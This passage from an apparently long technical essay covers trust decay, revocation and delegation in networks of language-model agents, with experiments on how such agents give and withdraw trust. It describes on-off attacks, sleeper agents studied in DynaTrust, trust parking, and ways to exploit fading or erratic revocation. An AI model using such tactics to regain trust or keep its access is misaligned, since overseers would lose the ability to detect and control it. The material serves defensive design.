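| After 11 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| After 25 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the system that forgets shuts the agent out after three bad outcomes, while the other takes 11. The gap widens as the good record grows, and after 250 good outcomes the system that forgets still takes three bad ones, while the other takes 107.

Forgetting old evidence limits how high a score can go, because the score then rests on less evidence. With a forgetting factor λ of 0.9, even a perfect agent can't score above 0.92. At λ = 0 the limit is 0.67, so no agent would pass a cut-off of 0.7. Forgetting also makes scores noisier. At λ = 0.9, an honest agent that gets 80% of its work right would average 0.75 but spend roughly a quarter of its time below 0.7. Jøsang and Ismail advise choosing the factor to match how quickly agents are likely to change.

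Forgetting old evidence also lets good behaviour repair the score faster. If the agent in the table still gets work and reforms, its score climbs back above 0.7 after 13 good outcomes, compared with 35 if the system forgets nothing.

### The on-off attack

An attacker can exploit that quick repair by behaving well until its score is high, misbehaving for a while, and then behaving well again until the bad record fades. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) described agents that alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it. *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) studied attacks on trust scores in networks of devices that relay each other's traffic. In simulations, a trust system with defences could detect malicious devices and improve throughput.

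In *Defense of trust management vulnerabilities in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and Liu (2008) treat the on-off attack as a problem with any single forgetting factor. If the system forgets slowly, an agent with a good record can do a lot of damage before its score falls. If it forgets quickly, the score falls sooner, but the attacker also regains trust sooner. They propose forgetting bad behaviour more slowly than good.

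Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 and λ is 0.9 for all outcomes. If an agent misbehaves on every fifth request, its score never drops below 0.71, so it can carry on indefinitely. Now suppose the system keeps 0.9 for good outcomes but uses 0.99 for bad ones. A bad outcome then takes about 69 further outcomes to lose half its weight, instead of about seven. The same agent's score drops to 0.29, and to stay above the cut-off it could misbehave at most once in every 37 requests.

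The new rule also penalizes honest agents. The billing agent, which is right 95% of the time, would average only 0.64 and would usually be shut out. The clinic could lower its cut-off to 0.6, but then an attacker could misbehave once in 20 requests, as often as the billing agent makes an honest mistake. The system can't distinguish the two agents if it counts a wrong invoice and a stolen patient record as one bad outcome each.

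Srivatsa and colleagues calculate a trust score from an agent's recent results, its history and the difference between the two, giving a fall more weight than a rise. If recent results and history count equally, an agent whose results drop from 0.9 to 0.4 and one whose results rise from 0.4 to 0.9 would both score 0.65 before the change is counted. If the system then adds 10% of any rise and subtracts 60% of any fall, the improving agent gets 0.70 and the declining one 0.35.

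They also warn that if a system stores only the last few periods, it loses any record of earlier wrongdoing. The space needed to store every period keeps growing, so they keep recent periods in detail and average older ones over longer and longer stretches. Eight numbers can cover 255 periods this way.

In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) examined "redemption" schemes, which let an agent with a bad record regain trust. They found weaknesses in existing schemes and proposed one designed to distinguish temporary errors from disguised attacks. They tested it in a simulated wireless sensor network.

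### Heavier penalties in DynaTrust

Language-model agents make the same problem harder because they sometimes produce wrong or odd output without being malicious. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against sleeper agents, which behave normally until triggered. A small language model screens each message between agents, passes the clearly harmless ones, and refers the rest to a jury of other agents with relevant expertise and high trust scores. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and stated confidence.

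The verdict then changes the sender's score, which is calculated from the same kind of counts as the beta system. A bad outcome adds much more to the bad count than a good outcome adds to the good one. When a score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a replacement with the same role but an empty memory.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on groups of agents that write code, using four software frameworks and five language models. They mixed ordinary programming tasks with attacks at five to one. These are the average results:

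| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each exchange separately, stopped 48.7% of attacks. Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust without its trust history. The share of attacks it stopped fell by about 5 to 21 percentage points, and false alarms rose, with every combination of model and framework. This is good evidence that a record of past behaviour helps. But the tests used old models such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the attacks, so the 92.4% may not hold against a capable attacker today.

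In a separate run of 100 turns, a sleeper agent mixed 20 attacks with ordinary work. Its trust score dropped at turns 7 and 34, partly recovered each time, and did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69, when it reached 0.226. The agent stayed in the group until then, though its attacks did not necessarily succeed, because the screening could still block individual messages.

DynaTrust's published formula never discounts old evidence, so a patient attacker can build up good outcomes to offset later bad ones. If each bad outcome counts ten times as much as a good one, an agent that turns bad after 25 good outcomes would drop below a trust score of 0.3 after seven bad ones. After 250 good outcomes, it would take 59. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, two bad outcomes would be enough in either case. Adding forgetting to DynaTrust's heavy penalties therefore works better than using the penalties alone,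 although an honest agent could then lose its place after two mistakes in a row.

### Half-lives

Jøsang and Ismail's counts shrink only when a new outcome arrives, so a silent agent keeps its score. Other designs make the score fade with the calendar. Their formulas have a common form:

$$T_{\text{now}} = B + (T_{\text{last}} - B)\cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *B* is the level the score drifts towards, *t* is the number of days since the last evidence, and *h* is the half-life, the time the score takes to cover half the remaining distance to *B*. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026) sets *B* to 0.5 and *h* to 30 days. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (March 2026) sets *B* to 0 and *h* to about 69 days.

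| Design | 0.9 after 30 silent days | 0.9 after 180 | 0.1 after 30 | 0.1 after 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory, towards 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Agent skills, towards 0 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Beta counts or DynaTrust | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When no new evidence arrives, the shared-memory formula raises bad agents' trust scores as fast as it lowers good agents' scores. After six months, an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten has nearly the same score as one that was right nine times out of ten.

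The pardon is limited because waiting can never lift a score above 0.5, so an agent at 0.1 would never pass a cut-off of 0.7 just by staying silent. But a network that wants to admit newcomers has to set its cut-off at or below their starting score of 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.4, the agent gets back in after 60 days. Where anyone can register a new name, the agent could start again at 0.5 the same day, so fading gives it no added advantage. The pardon therefore does the most harm in networks that have made identities hard to replace.

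Under the skills formula, time alone can't raise a score, but it does lower the score of software that works and needs no updates. The scheme sorts packages into four levels, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A package with a perfect score loses the top level after 29 days without an update. After 139 days it falls to the bottom level, labelled "unsigned", even if its signature is still valid. An author can prevent this by releasing trivial updates, much as Tray.ai refreshes tokens that nobody is using, although the reassessment after each update may catch known problems.

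### Whether silence is evidence

Silence is evidence against an agent only if untrustworthy agents go silent more often than trustworthy ones. A hijacked agent is often less likely to go silent, because the attacker took it over to use it. Uncertainty about an agent still grows during a silence, because the agent may have changed while nobody was watching.

A simple model turns this into the half-life formula. Suppose that each day there is a small chance that an agent changes so much that its record no longer helps predict its reliability, and that a changed agent is right half the time, like a stranger. The best estimate of its reliability then drifts towards 0.5 along exactly the curve above. A 30-day half-life corresponds to a 2.3% chance of such a change each day, so half of all agents change this much within a month. If agents changed this much only once every six months on average,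 the right half-life would be about 125 days.

Some changes to an agent are visible, such as a new model version or a new owner. Hu and Rong advise reassessing agents after such changes, which implies that a network can reset an agent's score when one is reported and otherwise leave it alone. Scores then need to fade only to account for changes that nobody reports.

*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026), a draft that expired in October 2026, proposes treating an agent's silence as a warning sign. Every agent sends a signal at least every two minutes to show that it is running. After five minutes without one, other agents mark it as suspect, though it can recover as soon as the signals resume. Independent scanners also check agents' behaviour, and an agent that misses more than two checks in a row loses trust faster.

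Pelto calls silence in one setting a weak signal, because the agent may have nothing to do there. Silence in two or more unrelated settings within five minutes counts as a strong signal and cuts the score by 40%. An agent at 0.65 would fall to 0.39, which is low enough for quarantine. But a power failure or a broken connection also silences an agent everywhere at once. Pelto's draft allows for planned outages by letting an agent announce up to an hour of maintenance, but an agent can't announce a crash in advance.

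### Specialists who are rarely called

Reliable agents that are rarely used lose the most when scores fade. In the shared-memory design, even an agent with a perfect record drops below 0.7 after 40 days of inactivity. A specialist that the clinic calls once a quarter would be at 0.56 by its next call. The audit agent that reads the books once a year would be back at 0.5, and its score would no longer reflect its past good work.

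Other rules in the same design also keep the specialist's score low. Each subject is scored separately, so a good record in coding doesn't raise the specialist's score in medicine. High-stakes decisions use a cautious lower bound, which gives the quarterly specialist just 0.51 for a year of four correct answers out of four, before any fading.

Fading can change which answer the group accepts. When two agents write conflicting facts to the shared memory, the design scores their claims on recency, evidence and trust, each weighted one third, and picks a winner only if the totals differ by at least 0.05. Suppose a specialist with a trust score of 0.9 disagrees with a busy generalist at 0.7, and their claims are equal on recency and evidence. The specialist wins by 0.067. After a month of silence, the specialist's trust score has also fallen to 0.7, so the system keeps both claims and leaves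 the conflict open. After four months it has fallen to 0.525, and the generalist wins. The design's tests vary the weight given to trust but not how fast trust fades, so they don't show how often this would matter.

If other agents stop calling the specialist because its score has faded, it also gets no chance to produce the results that would restore the score.

Fading the counts instead of the score would lower trust more slowly. A specialist with 12 good outcomes and no bad ones scores 0.93 under the beta formula. Halving the score's distance from 0.5 every 30 days would take it to 0.55 after three months. Halving the counts at the same rate would leave 1.5 good outcomes and a score of 0.71. A specialist with a longer record would lose even less of its score, which is sensible as long as the agent has not changed.

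Pelto suggests measuring silence against each agent's usual pattern of activity, with slower decay in settings where agents are seldom active. Eleven quiet months would then be normal for the audit agent, while one quiet day would be unusual for the billing agent. Pelto acknowledges that this allows "trust parking", in which an agent earns a high score in a quiet setting, where it fades slowly, and then uses it in a busy one. This is possible because each agent in Pelto's design has a single score across all settings. Separate scores for each subject prevent this, but they lead to the thin records described above.

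### Forgiving old offences

One reason to let old offences fade is that the vendor may have fixed the fault or replaced the model, so the bad record describes software that no longer exists. Li and colleagues also object to defences that permanently block an agent once flagged, because language models make occasional errors and the group loses a useful member each time. In their tests, a group that isolated agents after one failed check completed over a fifth fewer ordinary tasks than it otherwise would have.

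However, attackers can wait, and software loses almost nothing by waiting. If 60 quiet days are enough to clear a record, an attacker with a dozen agents can leave most of them idle while the others work. Forgiveness that depends on good work is harder to exploit, because the attacker has to do something useful to earn it. Jøsang and Ismail's system works this way, since old outcomes fade only as new ones arrive. But an agent that is shut out can't produce new outcomes, so the network would have to give it small, closely checked jobs where a failure does little harm. Agents built on language models may also forgive faster or slower than the formula specifies, and researchers have begun to measure how quickly they do.

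DynaTrust gives an expelled agent's role to a new agent instead of letting the old one regain trust. One replacement reached a trust score of about 0.95 within three turns and correctly blocked a new attack at turn 89. Starting without the old agent's memory fixes the problem if a malicious message had corrupted that agent. But if the fault lies in the model or the role's instructions, the replacement has it too.

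### Keeping a revocation out of the score

Suppose the clinic learns that someone has stolen the billing agent's key, and the administrator sets the agent's trust score to zero. If the score drifts back towards 0.5 with a 30-day half-life, it reaches 0.25 after 30 days and passes 0.4 after 70. If the cut-off for access is 0.4, the thief then gets back in, although nobody has decided to restore access and the key is still compromised.

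Pelto's draft has a similar weakness. An explicit revocation puts an agent into the same quarantine as a low score. Any quarantined agent can leave by passing an entry test of its reasoning, and its trust score then restarts at 0.5. To regain full trust, it must spend at least two hours on probation and pass several more checks. None of these steps involves checking whether the reason for the revocation still holds, and an agent with a stolen key may reason well enough to pass the entry test.

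A revocation that is meant to last therefore needs its own record, which the verifier checks before it looks at the score. The record should not decay with time, and only a deliberate decision should remove it. That decision can depend on the reason for the revocation. A stolen key should stay revoked for good, while an agent that lost access for poor accuracy could be reviewed when its vendor replaces the model. Networks that expel agents after repeated low scores also need to record expulsions separately, or the expulsion will fade along with the scores that caused it.

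*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early draft for a proposed agent protocol, comes close to this. It keeps the trust score separate from the strength of the agent's proof of identity, and treats "revoked" and "suspended" as states of the agent rather than numbers. A score of 0.5 means there is too little evidence to judge.

Hood's scores also don't fade. Each one has a signed timestamp, and the verifier decides how old a score it will accept, much as Rivest proposed for certificates. The draft suggests a limit of 24 hours for reading data, five minutes for changing it and 30 seconds for payments. Once a score is too old, the verifier needs a new one from the issuer. Under a fading formula, a score of 0.7 could belong to a mediocre agent that worked this morning or to an excellent one that has been inactive for a month. A verifier that sees the original score and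 its date can tell the two apart.

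## How language-model agents drop and rebuild trust

A half-life or forgetting factor sets in advance how fast a network's trust scores change. But agents built on language models also choose whom to contact and whose work to check, and no formula governs those choices. Two experiments from 2026 measured them. One recorded which agents stayed in touch, and the other counted how often agents paid to check a teammate.

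### Fifty agents with no tasks

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put fifty agents into a closed social world and gave them no task. Each agent had a fixed persona (a written description of the character it played) and a memory that it wrote itself. It could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. Messages from others went into a queue, and the agent could answer or ignore them. The software woke any agent that had been inactive for 30 minutes.

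The researchers ran the same world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. All agents used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. In the first hours, almost every agent was in contact with others. After 65 hours, the connected core of the network had shrunk to a few pairs.

To measure this, the researchers classified every pair of agents each hour. A pair was *new* if the two had never been in contact, *talking* if they had been in contact for fewer than seven hours in a row, *sustained* from the seventh hour, and *silent* if they had been in contact before but not in the current hour. The table gives the chance of each state in the following hour. Four figures are published averages (0.565, 0.042, 0.814 and 0.014), and the others follow by subtraction.

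| State this hour | Silent next hour | Talking next hour | Sustained next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 56.5% | 39.3% | 4.2% |
| Sustained | 18.6% | – | 81.4% |
| Silent | 98.6% | 1.4% | – |

At these rates, a pair would stay in the talking state for about 1.6 hours on average, then fall silent about 93% of the time. In an average run, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became sustained.

If 81.4% of the "sustained" pairs continue each hour, fewer than 1% would last another 24 hours without a break. A pair counts as silent after one hour without contact, whereas the idle limits on accounts and tokens can be 30 or 180 days.

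### Whether silent pairs come back

Alisch and colleagues describe silence as "close to absorbing", which means that pairs rarely leave it. That is true from one hour to the next, but small hourly chances add up. If every silent pair had a 1.4% chance of resuming contact each hour, the share that resumed within a day would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{24} \approx 0.29$$

By the same arithmetic, 55% would resume within the 56 hours the analysis covers, and 91% within a week. The hourly rate differed between runs, and a rate one standard deviation lower or higher would change the daily figure to 21% or 35%.

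The rate may not be constant, though. The 1.4% averages pairs that stopped talking an hour ago with pairs that stopped two days ago. In *A Bayesian semi-parametric approach for modeling memory decay in dynamic social networks*, Arena, Mulder and Leenders (2021) point out that the chance of new contact depends on how much contact two parties have had and how long ago, with recent contact generally counting for more. Suppose one silent pair in ten has a 14% chance of resuming each hour and the other nine never resume. The average in the first hour would still be 1.4%, but only about 10% of the pairs would resume within a day, and almost none after that.

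The effect of an idle limit depends on which case holds. If the rate is constant, a pair that has been silent for a day is exactly as likely to resume in the next hour as a pair that has just stopped. The length of the silence then doesn't indicate whether the tie is still useful, so an idle limit would cut useful and useless ties alike. In the mixed case, more than 99% of the pairs still silent after a day would never talk again, so a one-day limit would do almost no harm. The published average fits both cases, and telling them apart would require calculating the revival rate separately for each length of silence.

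### Contact is not trust

Two agents counted as in contact if one messaged the other, mentioned it, or read one of its posts. But an agent can read posts by an agent it would never rely on, and it can rely on one it has no current reason to contact, as the clinic relies on the audit agent that reads its books once a year. No agent in this world held a grant or lost anything by believing a false message, so a pair that fell silent had not withdrawn any trust.

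How fast contact fades also depends heavily on the model. The Qwen agents had an average of 3.2 sustained partners each, and agents using Meta's Llama 4 Scout had 2.6. Agents using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 39 out of a possible 49, and those using GLM-4.5-Air had 23, though the last two figures each come from a single run. Qwen agents given a different set of personas kept 13 partners. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task to keep more contacts than the idle agents they tested. The 56.5% and 1.4% therefore describe one model in one setting.

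Twenty-three pairs became sustained in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected by chance after allowing for some agents being more sociable than others. The best predictor of which pairs would last was how much the two agents talked when they first met. Similarity in personality was a weak predictor.

A follow-up test is more relevant to stale trust because it changed an agent without changing its name. The researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their personas in place. In 24 hours without the swap, Leonard's regular partner, an agent called Mary, sent Leonard 574 messages. After the swap, Mary sent none to Leonard and 30 to Jacquelynn, which now had Leonard's memory. Leonard still sent Mary 272 messages, so Mary was not just answering whoever wrote.

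Nobody had told Mary about the swap, but Mary shifted contact to the agent that behaved like the old partner. In Pilot Protocol, where a tie belongs to a cryptographic key, Mary's tie would have stayed with Leonard. This was one swap in one world, and Leonard's altered style was easy to notice, whereas an attacker who took over an agent would try to keep its style the same.

### What people lose when they lose touch

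*Reorganization and Tie Decay Choices* (Kleinbaum, 2018) describes an early study by Ronald Burt, who followed business ties among investment bankers for four years. Burt argued that people thrown together by circumstance start relationships partly out of politeness. Some then find that they don't enjoy each other's company or can't work well together, and they move on to more compatible contacts. The fifty agents seem to have followed much the same pattern, starting with a broad set of ties and quickly narrowing it. If Burt's explanation holds for them, most of the ties that ended in silence had little value.

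But people are selective about which ties they let fade. Kleinbaum studied a business school that randomly reassigned its students to new class sections, so former classmates no longer met automatically. Students tended to keep the contacts who were valuable to them, who saw them as friends in return, or who shared other friends with them. They could choose well because they already knew these people, whereas anyone starting a new relationship has to guess. *Managing Relationship Decay*, by Roberts and Dunbar, followed people's personal networks for 18 months and found that friendships declined more slowly when people put effort into them.

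A tie can also last longer when a person's other relationships are connected to it. In *Attachment, decay, and social network*, Burt found that women who had taken an MBA at the University of Chicago lost about half their attachment to the school over twenty years, and that the decline was slower among women whose other relationships were connected to the school. An idle limit counts only idle days, so it doesn't account for a tie's value or the relationships around it.

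Burt had also written that relationships "die of natural causes" if nobody makes an effort. Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011), in *Dormant Ties*, tested whether they really die. They asked 224 executives on part-time MBA courses to get back in touch with two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one formerly close and one formerly distant, and to ask for advice on a current work project. The 129 executives who completed both surveys rated these two people and two of their current contacts. These are the average ratings, where higher is better:

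| | Current, close | Current, distant | Dormant, once close | Dormant, once distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful advice | 5.63 | 5.20 | 5.70 | 5.59 |
| New ideas | 5.07 | 4.94 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Trust | 5.86 | 4.17 | 5.47 | 4.50 |
| Shared outlook | 5.80 | 4.49 | 5.51 | 4.71 |

The dormant contacts' advice was at least as useful as that of current contacts, and more of it was new because they had spent the intervening years learning other things. Formerly close contacts were trusted less than current close ones, but the difference was only about a quarter of the gap between close and distant contacts. Levin and colleagues had no ratings from before the silence, so this comparison is indirect. They found no difference between contacts who had been dormant for three years and those dormant for longer. Under the 30-day half-life proposed for agents' shared memory, three silent years would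 reduce a good record to almost nothing.

The executives chose whom to call, and they presumably avoided people they had fallen out with. So a second group listed ten dormant contacts in order of preference, then called their first choice and another contact the researchers drew at random from the list. Contacts near the bottom were about as useful as those at the top. But the executives had thought all ten worth calling, and the study looked for benefits, not harm. One executive did reach someone who had been angry with him for years.

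A former colleague also can't do much damage while the tie is dormant. The executive decides during the call what to reveal, and the colleague has no key to the office. People remember the relationship, but the memory carries no standing permission. A permanent tie in Pilot Protocol keeps the permission but little memory of the relationship.

An agent network could copy the human arrangement by letting a partner's permission lapse but keeping the record of who it was, what it did well and how to reach it. If the hospital's backup supplier came back after three years, someone would have to approve it again, but nobody would have to search for it or start a new record.

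### Paying to check a teammate

Chen measured trust by what agents give up to avoid relying on each other. In the survival game, four players must give a four-part password to escape. Each player has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. Players can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other three puzzles, but not the answer itself.

In each round, a player can pass, pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a random player dies. Each player starts with four coins and scores the coins it has left if it escapes.

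The model under test plays three of the four players. The fourth, D, follows a script that decides whether it is right or wrong in each game. No one announces D's mistakes, so the other players have to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer.

Models differ in how cautious they are to begin with, so a raw count of checks can't separate that caution from distrust of teammates. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which keeps nothing from earlier games. The ordinary version carries a running summary from one game to the next. If it checks less than the memoryless version when D is always right, the difference measures the trust that D and the other teammates have earned.

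| Checks per game | Without memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. The agents' reasoning fits this reading, since they cited D's record as the reason to stop checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The drop for GPT-5.4 mini is uncertain because Chen calls it significant in the main text but not in the statistical appendix.

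### After a failure

The last column of the table covers games in which D was right again after an opening mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as it would among strangers. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 checked more than at their trusting level but less than they did without memory. Chen describes Sonnet 4.6 the same way, but its figure of 2.19 is no higher than when D never failed.

An opening mistake prevents trust from forming. To test how later mistakes affect existing trust, Chen had D play three games correctly and then fail in the fourth and fifth. Over the games that D got right, Opus averaged 2.51 checks, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. Both still checked only about half as much as they did without memory, so the two failures removed part of their trust but not all of it.

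Models also differed in whom they checked. After D's opening mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory. Together with the totals, this implies that it checked D nearly three times as often as it would check a stranger, and everyone else about a quarter as often. Opus spread its extra checks more widely. When D failed in the fourth and fifth games, roughly half of them fell on teammates that had made no mistake. No agent lost authority, but these wasted checks resemble over-revocation, since the team re-examined reliable members because of one unreliable member.

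Trust took longer to return than to form. Within a few games, models checked a partner with a clean record less often. After an opening mistake, they reduced their checking only gradually, and most had not reached the rate they used for a trusted partner by the eleventh and last game. GPT-5.1 was the slowest to trust again. In the last three games after the failures in games four and five, it still directed 92% of its few checks at D.

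### Two failures together or apart

Chen also varied only the timing of the failures, keeping their number at two. The table shows the share of checks that the two Claude models aimed at D. An even split among the four puzzles would be 25%.

| Games that D got wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
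| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |

Two failures in a row at the start drew much more suspicion than two failures four games apart. Sonnet treated the separated failures like a single failure. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the timing mainly affected whom the models checked.

Part of the gap arises because, when D failed in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average took place before the second failure. That can't explain Sonnet's result, because its share never rose above the one-failure level on average. Opus's result is a bigger problem for the general claim, since Opus reacted less to consecutive failures in games 4 and 5 than to the separated ones. The good opening may have protected D's reputation, but if so, the order of events matters as well as the clustering.

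A trust score with a forgetting factor would rank the two schedules the other way. At a factor of 0.9, D would finish at 0.80 after failing in games 1 and 2, and at 0.79 after failing in games 1 and 5, because the failure in game 5 is more recent. Chen suggests that the models differ from this formula because they carry their history as a short summary, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" while two separate ones look like isolated slips. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the summaries to test it.

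If it is right, an outage could do lasting damage to a reliable agent's standing. Suppose the clinic's billing agent loses its database connection for an hour and gets ten requests wrong in a row. The scheduling agent might keep double-checking the billing agent's work long after the fault is fixed, even though its official trust score has recovered.

### What the checking cost

The game rewarded models that checked little and decided quickly. These are the average coins that each player kept, out of a possible four:

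| | D always right | D wrong in game 1 | Games 1 and 2 | Games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 3.26 | 2.87 | 2.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.44 | 2.54 | 2.38 | 2.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.86 | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 1.03 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner but lost half its coins when D failed twice. Sonnet earned less with a reliable partner but did better with an unreliable one. The best model for a clinic might therefore depend on how often its agents fail.

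Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that never stopped checking, came last every time. Its heavy checking prevented some deaths from wrong passwords but led to many more because nobody volunteered. In games with an unreliable D, less than 1% of its players died from a wrong password, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.1. About 56% died because nobody had volunteered, compared with 11% for GPT-5.1.

Agents that form more trust do not always keep more coins. GPT-5.4 mini formed little trust, yet with a reliable partner it kept more coins than either Claude model because it had checked very little from the start. Checking so little would cost it many coins in a game where partners were usually wrong.

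The samples were small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the reliable partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored better when D failed once than when D never failed, which gives some idea of the noise. D also followed a fixed script, so it could not apologise, explain a mistake or time its failures to do the most damage. The tests used one game with simple arithmetic, and the models are older than today's leading ones. The direction of the main effect, that capable models check a proven partner less, is well supported, but the exact rates probably won't carry over to other work.

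### Silence without a loss of trust

In the world that Alisch and colleagues built, contact faded although no rule required it and no partner had to fail first. In Chen's game, checking rose and fell with D's results, but the games came one after another, so the experiment doesn't show whether trust would also fade during a long silence. A direct test would let two agents build up a good record, keep them apart for several simulated months, and then count the checks in their first game back.

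Until someone runs that test, the safer guess is that old trust returns almost in full. The summary "D has been right ten times" reads the same after a year as after a day, unless the agent also sees the date and has a reason to discount it. The executives Levin studied also kept most of their trust after years without contact, but they could tell within the first minutes of a phone call whether the other person had changed.

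Drifting apart also leaves every grant between two agents in force, so it doesn't make a network safe by itself. But a network that records when each pair was last in contact can find dormant ties and flag them so that someone can decide whether they should continue.

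## Withdrawing a delegation that other agents depend on

Withdrawing a delegation can affect agents that neither gave nor received it. In the clinic, suppose the billing agent and the scheduling agent each let the reminder agent read patients' names and phone numbers. The reminder agent uses them to ask patients for deposits they owe and to remind them of appointments. It passes the same access on to another company's texting agent, which sends the messages.

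The clinic then stops taking deposits, so the billing agent withdraws its delegation. The reminder agent still has appointments to announce, and cutting off its access would be over-revocation, because patients would miss those appointments needlessly. But if the billing agent had been the reminder agent's only source of authority, both the reminder agent and the texting agent should lose access. Leaving the texting agent connected would be under-revocation.

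### Eight kinds of revocation

Database designers met this problem long before agents existed. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, sorted the methods that database systems used by three choices, each with two options, which makes eight kinds of revocation. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, set out the choices as follows:

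| Choice | Milder option | Harsher option |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to those whom the recipient authorised? | They keep their access ("local") | They lose it unless someone else also authorised them ("global") |
| What happens to grants that the recipient holds from others? | They stay ("weak") | They go too, if those others depend on the revoker for their own authority ("strong") |
| What happens to the grant itself? | A block suspends it, and the revoker can lift the block later ("negative") | The system erases it ("delete") |

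The right choice depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and colleagues give the example of an employee who moves to another job in the company. The people that employee authorised have done nothing wrong, so the revocation should be local. The revoker reissues their grants in its own name, so the grants no longer depend on someone who has left the post. If the employee abused their access, the company has reason to distrust everyone the employee let in and should revoke globally.

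A strong revocation by the billing agent leaves the scheduling agent's grant in place, because neither of the clinic's two managers depends on the other. Both managers get their authority from the administrator, so if the administrator had also authorised the reminder agent directly, a strong revocation of that grant would remove the managers' grants to that agent as well. That would be appropriate if the reminder agent had leaked patient data, but not if the clinic had only stopped taking deposits.

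Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, later found that some of the eight kinds of revocation behave erratically. Suppose the administrator has authorised both the billing agent and the reminder agent, and now revokes the billing agent with a strong, global deletion. The reminder agent keeps its access unless the billing agent delegated to it just before the revocation. In that case, the reminder agent loses its access too, including what the administrator gave it directly. A hijacked billing agent that expected to be revoked could therefore delegate to useful agents to make them lose their access. Cramer and Casini proposed new definitions under which the timing of the delegation makes no difference.

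### Tracing every path to a root

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for networks of AI agents in which any one valid delegation is enough. It starts from the *roots*, the parties whose authority does not come from anyone else in the network, such as the clinic's administrator. An agent has authority if an unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a root. When someone withdraws a link, the agents that should lose authority are those for which every such path used that link:

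$$\text{revoked}(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

Here *G* is the network of delegations, *e* is the withdrawn link, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have a path from a root. Software can compute reach(*G*), remove *e*, compute the set again, and revoke the agents that are no longer in it. For 2,000 agents this took about two milliseconds. In the older classification, this is a weak, global deletion.

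The table applies the rule to the clinic and compares it with three simpler methods. A cascade revokes the agent at the end of the withdrawn link and everything below it.

| Situation | Who should lose access | Full cascade | Cascade inside the clinic only | Rule applied to each link separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers delegated, and billing withdraws | Nobody | Reminder and texting agents | Reminder agent | Nobody |
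| Only billing delegated, and it withdraws | Reminder and texting agents | Reminder and texting agents | Reminder agent | Reminder and texting agents |
| Both delegated, and both withdraw at once | Reminder and texting agents | Reminder and texting agents | Reminder agent | Nobody |

In the first row, the full cascade wrongly cuts off two agents. The cascade that stops at the clinic's boundary wrongly cuts off the reminder agent in that row. In the other two rows, it leaves an outside company's texting agent with access to patients' phone numbers. Ordinary revocation tools often stop at such a boundary because an organisation can delete only the grants held in its own systems.

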